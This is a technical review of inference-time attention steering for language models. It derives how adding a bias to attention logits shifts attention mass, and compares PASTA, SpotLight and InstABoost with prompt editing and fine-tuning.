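# Inference-Time Attention Steering of Language Models, Compared with Fine-Tuning

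## Attention, highlighted text and fine-tuning: the basics

Attention steering is a way to make a trained language model give more weight to chosen parts of its prompt. It alters a calculation inside the model, called attention, while the model produces an answer, without changing its trained parameters. Fine-tuning, the more common way to change how a model responds, changes those parameters through further training. The practical questions are when steering improves an answer, when it makes one worse, and when fine-tuning would be better.

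Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) give a typical example in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*. The prompt contains a biography of Winnie, an American photographer, followed by an instruction to give her occupation in JSON, a format of labelled fields that other software can read. LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, repeated the biography in slightly different words and produced no JSON. When Zhang and colleagues steered its attention towards the instruction, it returned a JSON record with the name "Winnie" and the occupation "photographer". Without steering, LLaMA-7B produced valid JSON for 60% of a test set of 5,000 such prompts, and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, did so for 29%.

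The prompt contained everything the model needed, but the instruction had too little influence on the output. A prompt influences the output through attention.

### How attention works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives a range of 12 to 96 or more layers. The vectors passed between layers are called hidden states. Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network processes each token separately, so only attention moves information between tokens' vectors. An instruction can therefore only affect words the model generates later through attention.

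Each layer runs several copies of the attention step in parallel, called heads. GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, has 20 heads in each of its 36 layers, or 720 in all. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors:

- the query, which represents the token as the current position, the one that gathers information;
- the key, which represents the token as a candidate for comparison with a query;
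- the value, which carries the content that the head passes on.

The head takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of each token up to and including the current one, and divides by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Without the division the numbers can grow large enough to disturb training. The result is the attention logit, the score a query gives a key. A function called the softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which yields positive numbers that add up to one. These are the attention weights. The head's output for the current token is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole calculation is

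$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so a causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones. The mask sets the logits of later tokens to minus infinity, and the softmax turns those into weights of zero.

This example uses made-up numbers and a prompt of four tokens, "Mary", "doctor", "as" and "JSON". The first two stand for the biography and the last two for the instruction. The dimension d is 4, and the query at "JSON" is (1, 1, 1, 1). The keys of the four tokens are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The dot products are 4, 2, 0 and 2, and dividing them by √4 gives the logits 2, 1, 0 and 1. Raising e to these powers gives 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 2.72, which add up to 13.83. Dividing each by that total gives the last row of the following table. The other rows come from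 queries of the same kind, and the causal mask produces the zeros.

| Query token | Weight on "Mary" | Weight on "doctor" | Weight on "as" | Weight on "JSON" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| doctor | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| as | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0 |
| JSON | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

The attention mass of a span of text is the sum of the attention weights on its tokens, for one query in one head. In the last row, the instruction has a mass of 0.07 + 0.20 = 0.27 and the biography has 0.73. Suppose both biography tokens have the value (1, 0) and both instruction tokens have the value (0, 1). The head's output at "JSON" is then (0.73, 0.27), which comes mostly from the biography. Attention steering increases the instruction's attention mass, which raises the second number.

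A token can receive a lot of attention and still have little influence on the model's prediction. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) breaks a prediction down into contributions from each prompt token, and finds that each contribution depends on both the token's attention weight and how well its value vector aligns with the word being predicted.

When a model generates text, the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same from one step to the next, so the software stores them in a key-value cache. At each step, the head computes a query, key and value only for the new token, then compares that query with the stored keys.

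### Changing the prompt, the computation or the weights

The simplest remedy for a neglected passage is to edit the prompt. A user can reword the instruction, move it, repeat it, add worked examples, or put marks around it, although asterisks and quotation marks don't emphasize text well. Editing works with any model, including one the user can reach only through a website, but its effects are hard to predict. When Zhang and colleagues moved most of the JSON instruction from after the biography to before it, GPT-J's rate of valid JSON rose from 29% to 63%, while LLaMA-7B's fell from 60% to 58%.

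A second option, attention steering, changes the model's computation but leaves the prompt's wording and the model's parameters as they are. A model whose parameters stay fixed is called frozen. The user, or a program acting for the user, marks some of the prompt's tokens as the highlighted span, and the software raises their share of attention in some or all heads. This requires access to the model's internals, so nearly all the research uses models with downloadable weights.

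Activation steering also acts on a frozen model, but it adds a vector to the hidden states to induce a behaviour, such as a cheerful tone. A common way to compute the vector is to run the model on texts with and without the behaviour, then subtract the average hidden state of the second group from that of the first. Attention steering needs no such vector because the prompt already contains the text to be emphasised. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) describes the difference as one between changing what the model knows and controlling where it looks. This distinction is useful but not strict, because changing a head's attention weights changes its output and therefore the hidden states of every later layer. In practice, the important difference is that attention steering can only strengthen text in the prompt, whereas an added vector can push a model towards something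 that isn't there.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which are its learned parameters, including the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. Attention weights, despite their name, are not learned parameters; the model computes them afresh for each prompt. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example inputs with the outputs they want, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make those outputs more probable. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original matrices and trains a small correction to some of them. The model then uses W + PR in place of a matrix W, where P is tall and narrow and R is short and wide. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. If P has 8 columns and R has 8 rows, together they have 65,536 entries, or 0.4% as many.

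Instruction tuning is defined by its training data, which are instructions of many kinds, each paired with a good response. Developers can do it with full fine-tuning or with LoRA. It turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an instruction-tuned model. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Post-training*, point out the limits of what one can expect from a model trained only to predict the next word. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) illustrates the difference with the base and instruction-tuned versions of Ministral-3-8B and a prompt from someone who feels overwhelmed at work and wants advice. The base version treats the prompt as text to continue, since nothing in its training marked the prompt as one side of a conversation.

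Instruction tuning helps with the Winnie problem, but unevenly. Zhang and colleagues also tested Vicuna-7B, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B. Vicuna followed an instruction to replace "he" and "she" with "they" 96% of the time, compared with 72% for LLaMA-7B. On the JSON task the gain was small, from 60% to 65%. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) shows a similar failure in the newer Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. The prompt listed several instructions, including one not to discuss investments, and then asked about investments. The model discussed Bitcoin and Ethereum, and its attention to the instructions was low throughout.

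### Forerunners of attention steering

Researchers were adding terms to attention logits before anyone offered the technique to users as a way to highlight text. In *On-the-Fly Attention Modulation for Neural Generation*, Dong, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) tried to stop GPT-2 Large from repeating itself. Even after they fine-tuned it to continue short stories, 35% of the consecutive sentences it wrote were exact copies. During these repeats, the model's attention to the prompt's sentences hardly changed. They therefore added a term inside the softmax equal to one divided by the attention a sentence had received at the previous step, so the sentences that had received the least attention got the largest boost. Repetition fell to 17%. For a second task, writing a sentence that uses every word on a list, they used a term that favoured the words still missing.

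Dong and colleagues also varied the amount of fine-tuning data in that second task, which allows an early comparison of steering with training. After fine-tuning on 10 examples, the model used 27% of the listed words, and adding the attention term raised this to 37%. After fine-tuning on the full training set, it used 77%, and the term raised this to 79%. More training data increased the use of listed words far more than the attention term did, and the term added less when the model had been trained on more data.

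In *Controlling the Focus of Pretrained Language Generation Models*, Ji, Glass and colleagues (2022) let a person choose which sentences of a conversation or news article to emphasise. They used encoder-decoder models, in which one stack of layers processes the input and another writes the output. Their main proposal, focus vectors, falls between steering and fine-tuning. The model stays frozen, but two small sets of trained numbers scale and shift the hidden states of the input, one for highlighted tokens and one for the rest. For comparison, they also tried a simpler method called attention-offset, which adds a positive constant to the attention logits of the highlighted tokens in every head that the output stack uses to attend to the input.

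That baseline is essentially what later researchers call attention steering, and its results were mixed. Ji and colleagues scored the outputs with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference text. On dialogue the constant raised the score from 17.0 to 21.1, slightly above the 20.8 of the trained focus vectors. On news summaries the score rose only from 43.5 to 44.0, while focus vectors reached 45.9, and larger constants made the output worse. Ji and colleagues suspected that the depth of the summarising model's encoder limited the gain. By the last of its six layers, each token's vector contains much information from the surrounding text, so extra weight on a token no longer singles out that token's content. The dialogue model's encoder had only two layers. The explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in task.

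They had another reason to distrust attention as a means of control. The input sentence with the highest attention weight was one that people had highlighted in only 29% of dialogues and 40% of news articles. When they instead ranked sentences by how much deleting each one damaged the prediction, the top sentence was a highlighted one in 62% of dialogues and 64% of news articles.

*Coherence boosting* (2021) addresses the same weakness, too little use of distant text, without changing attention. The method runs the model on the full context and again on only the last part of it, then combines the two sets of next-word probabilities to favour words that the full context makes more likely. In one example, a speaker introduces herself as Natasha and later has to repeat her name. The model gave "Natasha" a probability of 1.7%, behind "Alex", when it had the full conversation, and 0.004% when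 it had only the recent text. Raising the first probability to the power 1.5, dividing by the square root of the second and rescaling brought "Natasha" to 20.5%. On LAMBADA, a test in which the last word of a passage depends on sentences far back, the method raised the accuracy of a 350-million-parameter GPT-2 from 57% to 74%. Larger models worked best with a weaker correction, which suggests that they already made better use of distant text. The method boosts the influence of all text outside the recent context, so a user cannot choose a single sentence to emphasise.

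*AtMan* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023), which came from research on explaining predictions, multiplies the attention logits of one token by a factor in all heads and layers and measures how the prediction changes. Given "Ben likes to eat burgers and", the model's loss on the continuation "fries" (a measure of how improbable the model finds it) was 1.72. Suppressing the tokens one at a time showed that "burgers" mattered most, with a score of 14.2. Factors above one amplify a token instead, and Deiseroth and colleagues used them to push a continuation towards either "soccer" or "math" when the prompt mentioned both. However, multiplication does not always work for highlighting, because logits can be negative. Multiplying a logit of −2 by 1.5 gives −3, which lowers the token's attention weight instead of raising it. Adding a positive constant to the logit, as Ji and colleagues did, always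 raises the weight.

Later in 2023 Zhang and colleagues combined these pieces in PASTA (Post-hoc Attention STeering Approach), the method behind the steered Winnie answer. PASTA let users highlight any part of a prompt to a general-purpose model without training the model, and it changed attention only in heads that had proved useful in trials on sample tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested it on instructions, long contexts and contradictory facts, and they published the code. Those tasks and that code gave later researchers a way to compare their own methods with PASTA. Venkateswaran and Contractor compared it with their method, SpotLight, and Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) compared it with InstABoost in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues also rewrote PASTA's rule as a constant added to attention logits,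 which puts PASTA in the same family as the baseline that Ji and colleagues had tried a year before PASTA.

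## What adding a constant to attention logits does

Attention steering adds a constant bias B to the logits of the highlighted tokens. We can derive its exact effect on a single head in a few lines of algebra.

### From logits to attention mass

Let s be the logit that the current query gives a highlighted token. The token's unnormalised weight, before the softmax divides by the total, is e^s. Adding the bias B changes this weight to e^(s+B) = e^B · e^s. The bias therefore multiplies the unnormalised weight of every highlighted token by the same number, M = e^B.

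Suppose the highlighted span had an attention mass of m, which leaves 1 − m for the other tokens. The bias turns the first amount into m·e^B and leaves the second as it was. Dividing by the new total gives the new mass:

$$m' = \frac{m\,e^{B}}{1 - m + m\,e^{B}}$$

In the four-token example above, the instruction "as JSON" had a mass of 0.27. With B = 1, its unnormalised weights rise from 1 and 2.72 to 2.72 and 7.39, while the biography's weights stay at 7.39 and 2.72. The two sums are now equal, so the instruction's mass is 0.50.

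In a long prompt, a short instruction may start with far less. The following table applies the formula to five starting masses.

| Mass before steering | B = 1 (M = 2.72) | B ≈ 2.3 (M = 10) | B ≈ 4.6 (M = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 2% | 5.3% | 16.9% | 67.1% |
| 10% | 23.2% | 52.6% | 91.7% |
| 50% | 73.1% | 90.9% | 99.0% |
| 90% | 96.1% | 98.9% | 99.9% |

The bias adds B to the log-odds, ln(m / (1 − m)), as you can see by dividing m' by 1 − m' and taking the natural logarithm. Raising a mass from 2% to 50% takes a bias of ln 49, or about 3.9, and another 3.9 raises it to 98%.

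The effect of a small bias B on a head's attention to the highlighted span depends on m, the share of attention the head already gives that span. *Folding Attention Biases into Keys* (Kanwat, 2026) gives the standard derivative of the softmax: when token i's logit rises, its weight p_i grows at the rate p_i(1 − p_i), and the weight p_j of any other token shrinks at the rate p_i·p_j. Adding these rates over all the highlighted tokens shows that m grows with B at the rate m(1 − m) at B = 0. This slope is 0.25 for a head with half its attention on the span, about 0.02 for a head with 2%, and 0.001 for a head with 0.1%. A bias of 0.1 therefore raises the first head's attention to the span by 2.5 percentage points and the second's by 0.2.

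Guardieiro and colleagues use this property to argue that a user can bias every head without first finding the useful ones, because heads that pay almost no attention to the instruction will hardly change. The argument depends on the bias being small. At M = 20, the largest multiplier they tried, a head that had 2% of its attention on the instruction ends up with 29% there, though one that had 0.1% reaches only 2%.

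### What the bias preserves and what it takes away

After normalisation, the bias multiplies each highlighted token's weight by M/D and every other token's weight by 1/D, where D = 1 − m + mM. Ratios within each group therefore stay the same. If a head gave "JSON" three times the weight of "as" before steering, it still does afterwards, and the ratio between any two words in the biography is also unchanged.

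The other tokens lose part of their total share. With m = 2% and M = 100, D is 2.98, so each keeps about a third of its former weight, and their total falls from 98% to 32.9%. Han, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *ZeroTuning* that, when a single token is boosted, the differences among the remaining weights shrink by the same factor. In this example, a gap of 10 percentage points between two unhighlighted words becomes 3.4. A passage the answer needs is cut by the same factor as an irrelevant one.

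The head's output can be written in the same terms. Let v_H be the average value vector of the highlighted tokens, with each token counted in proportion to its attention weight, and v_O the same average for the others. The output is

$$m'\,v_H + (1 - m')\,v_O$$

Since the ratios within each group are fixed, B doesn't change either group's average and only moves the output along the straight line between the two. In the four-token example, B = 1 moves the output from (0.73, 0.27) to (0.50, 0.50), and a very large B moves it close to (0, 1), the value of the instruction tokens. If those tokens' value vectors contain little information about the requested format, giving them more weight adds little of that information to the output.

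Adding the same constant to every logit has no effect, because it multiplies all the unnormalised weights and their total by the same number. Lowering the logits of the unhighlighted tokens by B therefore has the same effect as raising those of the highlighted tokens by B. In the heads it steers, PASTA multiplies the weights of unhighlighted tokens by 0.01 and rescales, which is equivalent to raising the logits of the highlighted tokens by B = ln 100, or about 4.6. If a head has 2% of its attention on a highlighted instruction, this raises it to 67.1%.

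### A bias as extra copies

Adding ln 2 to a token's attention logit doubles its unnormalised weight, so the head's output is the same as if the key-value cache held that token's key and value twice. Adding ln 3 is like storing them three times. The number of copies need not be whole. For example, B = 1 corresponds to about 2.72 copies of each highlighted token.

Engineers use this equivalence to shrink the key-value cache, a model's working memory. *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (Zweiger, Fu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a small part of the cache and gives each remaining key a bias, so that it also carries the attention mass of the dropped keys. Without the biases, later text would draw attention away from the shortened text. *Prune-and-Merge* (2026) applies the same correction to image models, where one token replaces several similar patches.

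Zhou, Tan and colleagues (*MOSAIC-VLA*, 2026) tested the arithmetic in complete models that control robots from camera images. They merged groups of image patches into single tokens and measured the log-odds of attention to the image. If a merged token stands for s patches but has only one key, the log-odds should fall by ln s. The table shows the median fall over 200 recorded inputs for π0.5, one of their two models.

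| Patches per merged token | Predicted fall, ln s | Measured fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 1.44 |
| 8 | 2.08 | 2.10 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 2.88 |

Adding ln s to the merged tokens' logits reversed 81% to 89% of the fall in this model and 80% to 82% in the other. Zhou and colleagues prove that the correction is exact when all patches in a group share one key and one value. Real patches differ, so a single averaged key cannot reproduce their combined attention mass for every query. Attention steering avoids this error because it leaves each highlighted token with its own key.

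Adding ln 2 to the attention logits of an instruction's tokens has the same effect as giving each token an exact duplicate, with the same key and value. Typing the instruction twice has a different effect, because the second copy has a new position and follows different text, so its keys and values differ from those of the first. It also makes the prompt longer.

### Adding to logits and adding to finished weights

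Zhang and colleagues considered adding a constant to the attention scores when they designed PASTA but decided against it. They argued that a large constant would make the scores of the highlighted tokens almost uniform, which would discard information and hurt performance. By "attention scores" they mean the weights that come out of the softmax, though many other researchers use the phrase for logits. Their objection therefore doesn't apply to adding a constant to logits.

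Suppose two highlighted tokens have attention weights of 1.5% and 0.5%, and the rest of the prompt has 98%. The following table compares two ways of raising the pair's combined weight to about 67%.

| Operation | First token | Second token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.5% | 0.5% | 3 to 1 |
| Add 1 to each finished weight, then rescale | 33.8% | 33.5% | 1.01 to 1 |
| Add ln 100 to each logit | 50.3% | 16.8% | 3 to 1 |

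Zhang and colleagues warned correctly that adding a constant to attention weights after the softmax erases the head's preference for the first token. Adding a constant to the logits preserves that preference, because the exponential turns the added constant into a multiplier. Their objection therefore does not apply to SpotLight or InstABoost, which both add to logits.

Venkateswaran and Contractor list as an advantage of SpotLight that it preserves rankings, unlike methods that manipulate probabilities directly. This is an advantage over adding to the attention weights, but not over PASTA, which multiplies the weights and so preserves the same ratios.

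### Longer prompts

The formula contains the starting mass m, which usually falls as a prompt grows. If a head gives every token the same logit, a 20-token instruction in a 1,000-token prompt has a mass of 2%. In the next table, the instruction stays the same and the rest of the prompt gets longer.

| Prompt length in tokens | Mass without steering | Mass with M = 100 | Bias needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
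| 1,000 | 2% | 67.1% | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 16.7% | 6.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.02% | 2.0% | 8.5 |

If the other text in the prompt grows a hundredfold, it cancels a hundredfold boost to the instruction. To keep its share of attention, the instruction needs another 2.3 of bias for every tenfold increase in the other text. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives the corresponding rule for one relevant token among N, whose logit must exceed the others by an amount that grows with ln N. With any fixed lead, the token's attention weight goes to zero as N grows. A bias that works on short test prompts may therefore be too weak for a long document, and one chosen for long documents may be too strong for a short question.

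Real attention heads give different tokens different logits, and irrelevant text often scores low. A thousand extra tokens with logits 5 below the instruction's draw only about as much attention away from it as seven tokens with logits equal to the instruction's. How much attention an instruction loses therefore depends on how high the added text's logits are relative to the instruction's, as well as on the length of that text.

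The loss can be severe when the added text resembles the target. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to name the one document in its prompt that answers a question. They chose many of the other documents for their apparent relevance. On questions from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches, the model was right 95.8% of the time with about 45,000 tokens of documents, but only 0.2% with about a million. In one middle layer, the correct document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, although the output's size hardly changed. Some heads still gave the correct document their highest logit, but the many other documents, with lower logits, together received much more attention.

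Gollapudi and colleagues recovered part of the loss by multiplying all logits by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents. Multiplication widens the gaps between logits, so it strengthens whatever a head already ranks first, and the user doesn't have to highlight a passage. Combined with a rule that limited some layers to a subset of the documents, this scaling raised accuracy at a million tokens to 20.0%. The additive bias has an advantage when the user already knows which passage matters, because it also works in heads that rank the passage low.

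### Attention sinks

The calculations so far treat the unhighlighted text as one block. In most language models, much of the attention that block receives goes to the first token, often a marker that opens every sequence and has no meaning of its own. An attention sink is a token that gets a lot of attention but carries little information. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often has the highest attention weight in 98% of heads. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that almost 80% of all attention went to the first token in a typical prompt to Llama 405B.

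Barbero and colleagues explain the sink as somewhere for a head to direct its attention when it has nothing useful to pass on. The head needs this because its attention weights must add up to one. They examined a head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends strongly to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the opening marker. The marker's value vector was the smallest of those they compared, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the hidden state. They also tested changing one word in the prompt, for example "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the other tokens' hidden states when the marker was removed.

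A positive bias on the instruction's logits takes attention from the sink and the rest of the text in proportion to how much each has. If a head puts 80% of its attention on the sink, 2% on the instruction and 18% on everything else, the bias takes attention from the sink and the other text in a ratio of 80 to 18.

| | Sink | Instruction | Other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 80% | 2% | 18% |
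| M = 10 | 67.8% | 16.9% | 15.3% |
| M = 100 | 26.8% | 67.1% | 6.0% |

At M = 10, the instruction gains 14.9 percentage points of attention, with 12.2 coming from the sink and only 2.7 from the other text. This suggests that moderate steering does less damage than the 14.9-point fall in attention outside the instruction would imply. However, a head that was close to inactive now writes the instruction's content into the hidden state, and whether that helps depends on how later layers use it.

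If the marked span in this example accidentally included the first token, most of the boost would go to the sink. A multiplier of 10 would raise the sink's share of attention to 95.5% and the instruction's only from 2% to 2.4%. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen, 2026) excludes the first four positions from its bias.

Changing attention to the sink can also alter a model's accuracy without any highlighting. Han and colleagues multiplied the first token's attention weight by a factor and rescaled the rest. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged the sentiment of film reviews better with a factor above one, and answered yes-or-no questions about a passage better with a factor below one. When they used labelled examples to choose the factor and the heads, the model's average accuracy on seven classification tasks rose by 11.7 percentage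 points from 59.6%. In steering experiments, highlighting an instruction also lowers the sink's weight, so part of any gain or loss may come from that change rather than from what the instruction says. Highlighting an unrelated passage for comparison would help separate the two effects.

It is not settled how much information the sink holds. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites a recent analysis reporting that the sink token holds structured information about the whole input and affects what the model writes. If so, taking attention from it does more harm than the small value vector in Gemma 7B suggests. Model designers have also found the sink hard to remove. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a test in which the first token still received substantial attention in several heads, even though the model had a separate, trainable sink.

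### From one head to a whole model

The formula for m' is exact for one head whose queries, keys and values are fixed. In a model with dozens of layers, only the first layer with a bias meets this condition. Later layers receive changed hidden states, so their starting mass m differs from what it would be without steering.

Zweiger and colleagues ran into this problem when they shortened the cache, because changes in early layers shifted the queries in later ones. They then processed the layers in order, measuring each layer's queries after shortening the cache in the earlier layers, which gave small but consistent improvements. They were trying to preserve the model's outputs, whereas steering is meant to change them, so it probably shifts the queries more.

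The result also depends on which queries the bias applies to. If it applies at every position, the tokens after an instruction attend more to the instruction, so their keys and values change in later layers. The instruction's content can then reach the answer through unhighlighted tokens. *COMPASS* (2025), a method for reducing false statements, adds its bias only in selected heads and only for the newest token's query, so the hidden states of earlier tokens stay unchanged.

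Prasad and colleagues added a bias to the image tokens of a vehicle ahead in a 36-layer driving model and measured how far the planned path moved. It moved 2.0 centimetres when they applied the bias in the first 8 layers and 67.6 centimetres when they applied it in all 36. They prove that the bias increases the attention mass on the vehicle, but they do not treat the proof as predicting how the path will change.

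## Three ways to set the bias: PASTA, SpotLight and InstABoost

PASTA, SpotLight and InstABoost all amount to adding a number to some of a model's attention logits. They differ in how they choose the number and which heads they apply it to. PASTA, from 2023, uses one large number in heads that did well in trials. SpotLight computes a new number for every query in every head. Venkateswaran and Contractor released it in 2025 and presented it at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026. InstABoost, released in 2025 and revised in 2026, uses one moderate number in every head.

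Guardieiro and colleagues show that the three methods fit one notation. Let s_ij be the logit that query i gives token j, and let G be the highlighted span. A method adds b_ij to the logit, and the new attention weight is

$$a'_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}+b_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}+b_{ik}}}$$

The sum runs over all the tokens that query i can attend to. Let m_i be query i's attention mass on G in one head before steering. Each method is a rule for choosing b_ij.

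### PASTA: a fixed bias in chosen heads

Zhang and colleagues define PASTA on the finished attention weights. In each steered head, the software does the following for every query:

1. Compute the attention weights as usual.
2. Multiply the weight of every unhighlighted token by α = 0.01.
3. Divide all the weights by their new total, m_i + α(1 − m_i).
4. Use the results to combine the value vectors.

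In the common notation, b_ij is ln α = −4.6 for tokens outside G and zero for tokens inside it, which has the same effect as a bias of +4.6 on the span. Zhang and colleagues shrink the other weights instead of enlarging the span's because this is more numerically stable. They warn against setting α to zero, which would remove the unhighlighted text from the steered heads.

Zhang and colleagues' software library makes the change by editing the attention mask, the table of added numbers that also stops tokens from attending to later ones. In one example, the prompt describes Mary, a doctor with a degree from UCSD, and asks for her occupation in JSON. The model replied that the answer should be in JSON format when it wasn't steered, but returned a JSON record with PASTA. The sample settings steer 15 heads of LLaMA-7B, all in the first 12 of its 32 layers.

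An implementer has to decide whether to lower the weight of the words the model has already written. The published equation does, because it lowers the weight of every token outside the highlighted span. The code in *PASTA*, IBM's documentation of an open-source version, lowers the weight of only the unhighlighted tokens in the prompt. The difference can be large. Suppose a head has 2% of its attention on the instruction, 88% on the rest of the prompt and 10% on the answer so far.

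| | Instruction | Rest of prompt | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2% | 88% | 10% |
| Published equation | 67.1% | 29.5% | 3.4% |
| IBM's code | 15.5% | 6.8% | 77.6% |

In IBM's version, most of the attention taken from the prompt goes to the part of the answer already written. This may help the model write coherently, but the instruction gains much less attention than you would expect from the equation, and its share shrinks further if the answer draws more attention as it grows.

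In "exclude" mode, highlighting two separate passages also lowers the attention scores of the passages themselves, because IBM's code handles them one at a time and subtracts 4.6 from the score of every prompt token outside the current passage. Each passage is lowered once and the rest of the prompt twice. The passages are still raised by 4.6 relative to the rest of the prompt, but they are lowered by 4.6 relative to the answer so far. In "include" mode, with α = 100, the code lowers each unhighlighted prompt token once and leaves the passages unchanged.

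### How PASTA chooses its heads

PASTA steers only some heads because Zhang and colleagues found that steering all of them made LLaMA-7B worse at producing JSON than no steering at all. They choose the heads by head profiling:

1. Collect several tasks in which part of the prompt is highlighted, with about 1,000 training examples for each.
2. On the first task, steer a single head, leave the others alone, and score the model's answers. Do this for every head in the model.
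3. Rank the heads by score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other tasks.
5. Keep the heads that rank in the top k on every task.

Suppose a model has five heads, A to E, and k is 3. If the ranking is C, A, E, B, D on one task and A, D, C, E, B on another, profiling keeps A and C.

Zhang and colleagues used four tasks. In two, the highlighted span is an instruction, either to answer in JSON or to replace "he" and "she" with "they". In Bias in Bios, the model has to name a person's occupation from a biography, and the highlighted span is the first sentence, which usually reveals the occupation. In CounterFact, the prompt gives an old fact and a new one that contradicts it, for example that Kevin Garnett used to play basketball but now plays baseball, and the new fact is highlighted.

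The number of heads kept depends on k. If the four rankings were independent, each of a model's n heads would be in the top k of all four with probability (k/n)⁴, so about n(k/n)⁴ heads would be kept by chance. The table compares that number with the number Zhang and colleagues kept.

| Model | k | Heads kept | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (1,024 heads) | 300 | 25 | 8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 400 | 53 | 24 |
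| LLaMA-7B | 500 | 86 | 58 |
| GPT-J (448 heads) | 250 | 52 | 43 |
| GPT-J | 275 | 72 | 64 |
| GPT-J | 300 | 111 | 90 |
| GPT-J | 350 | 153 | 167 |

In LLaMA-7B, three times as many heads appeared in all four lists at k = 300 as expected by chance, so some heads seem to be useful across tasks. In GPT-J, the overlap is close to chance, which suggests that a head's rank on one task was a poor predictor of its rank on another. The test was also lenient for GPT-J, since a k of 250 covers more than half of its heads. The chosen heads could still work better than random ones, because each did at least fairly well on every task.

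Zhang and colleagues tested PASTA in two settings. In the multi-task setting, they profiled on all four tasks, including the one being tested, but used different examples for the test. In the task-agnostic setting, they profiled only on the other three tasks, so the heads for the JSON task came from trials on pronouns, biographies and contradictory facts. This is closer to the position of a user with a new instruction and no labelled examples, but it still differs because Zhang and colleagues used cross-validation to choose how many heads to steer on each task. For LLaMA-7B, they chose 53 heads for JSON and 86 for the other tasks.

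How well a profile carries over to a task left out of the profiling depends on the task. Steering raised LLaMA-7B's rate of valid JSON from 60% to 88% when the profiling left out the JSON task, and to 97% when the profiling included it. For GPT-J, the rate rose from 29% to 47% without the task and to 92% with it. The gap was much smaller on changing pronouns, where steered GPT-J scored 92% when the profiling left that task out and 93% when the profiling included it. On Bias in Bios, the figures were 81% and 95%, and on CounterFact, leaving the task out did not lower performance.

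Zhang and colleagues also reused LLaMA-7B's heads in Vicuna-7B, its instruction-tuned version, and concluded that an instruction-tuned model needs no new profiling. That held for three of the four tasks. On the JSON task, the multi-task heads raised Vicuna's rate of valid output only from 65% to 66%. Heads chosen for their JSON results in LLaMA-7B raised it to 91%, and profiling Vicuna itself on 200 examples raised it to 99%. Profiling on so few examples seems to be enough, since LLaMA-7B produced 95.0% valid JSON with heads chosen on 200 JSON examples and 95.6% with heads chosen on 1,000.

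Profiling takes about two hours, according to *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*. In *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) shortened it for AutoPASTA, a version of PASTA in which the model picks the sentence to highlight. They first steer one layer at a time, with all its heads together, and keep the best few layers. They then test individual heads only in those layers. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, keeping six layers takes 32 + 6 × 32 = 224 trials instead of 1,024. This method can miss a useful head if the rest of its layer responds badly to steering.

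### SpotLight: a bias that depends on the shortfall

Venkateswaran and Contractor do without profiling and steer every head in every layer. The user sets a target t for the span's attention mass, and they used 0.1 for all their models and tasks. For each query in each head, the software does the following:

1. Compute the attention weights as usual and add up those on the span to get m_i.
2. If m_i is at or above t, change nothing.
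3. Otherwise, add ln(t/m_i) to the logit of every highlighted token.
4. Apply the softmax again.

The bias B is larger the further the span's m_i falls below the target t, and it shrinks to zero as m_i approaches t. B has a different value for every query, head and layer.

Despite its name, the target is a level that the steered heads approach from below. The bias multiplies the span's unnormalised mass by t/m_i, which turns m_i into exactly t. The mass of the other tokens stays at 1 − m_i, so the new total is t + 1 − m_i. Dividing by it gives

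$$m'_i = \frac{t}{1 + t - m_i}$$

If a head places an attention mass of 0.02 on the instruction and the target is 0.1, the bias is ln(0.1/0.02) = ln 5, or about 1.61. This raises the instruction's unnormalised mass to 0.1, while the other text keeps 0.98. After normalisation, the instruction's share is 0.1/1.08, or about 0.093.

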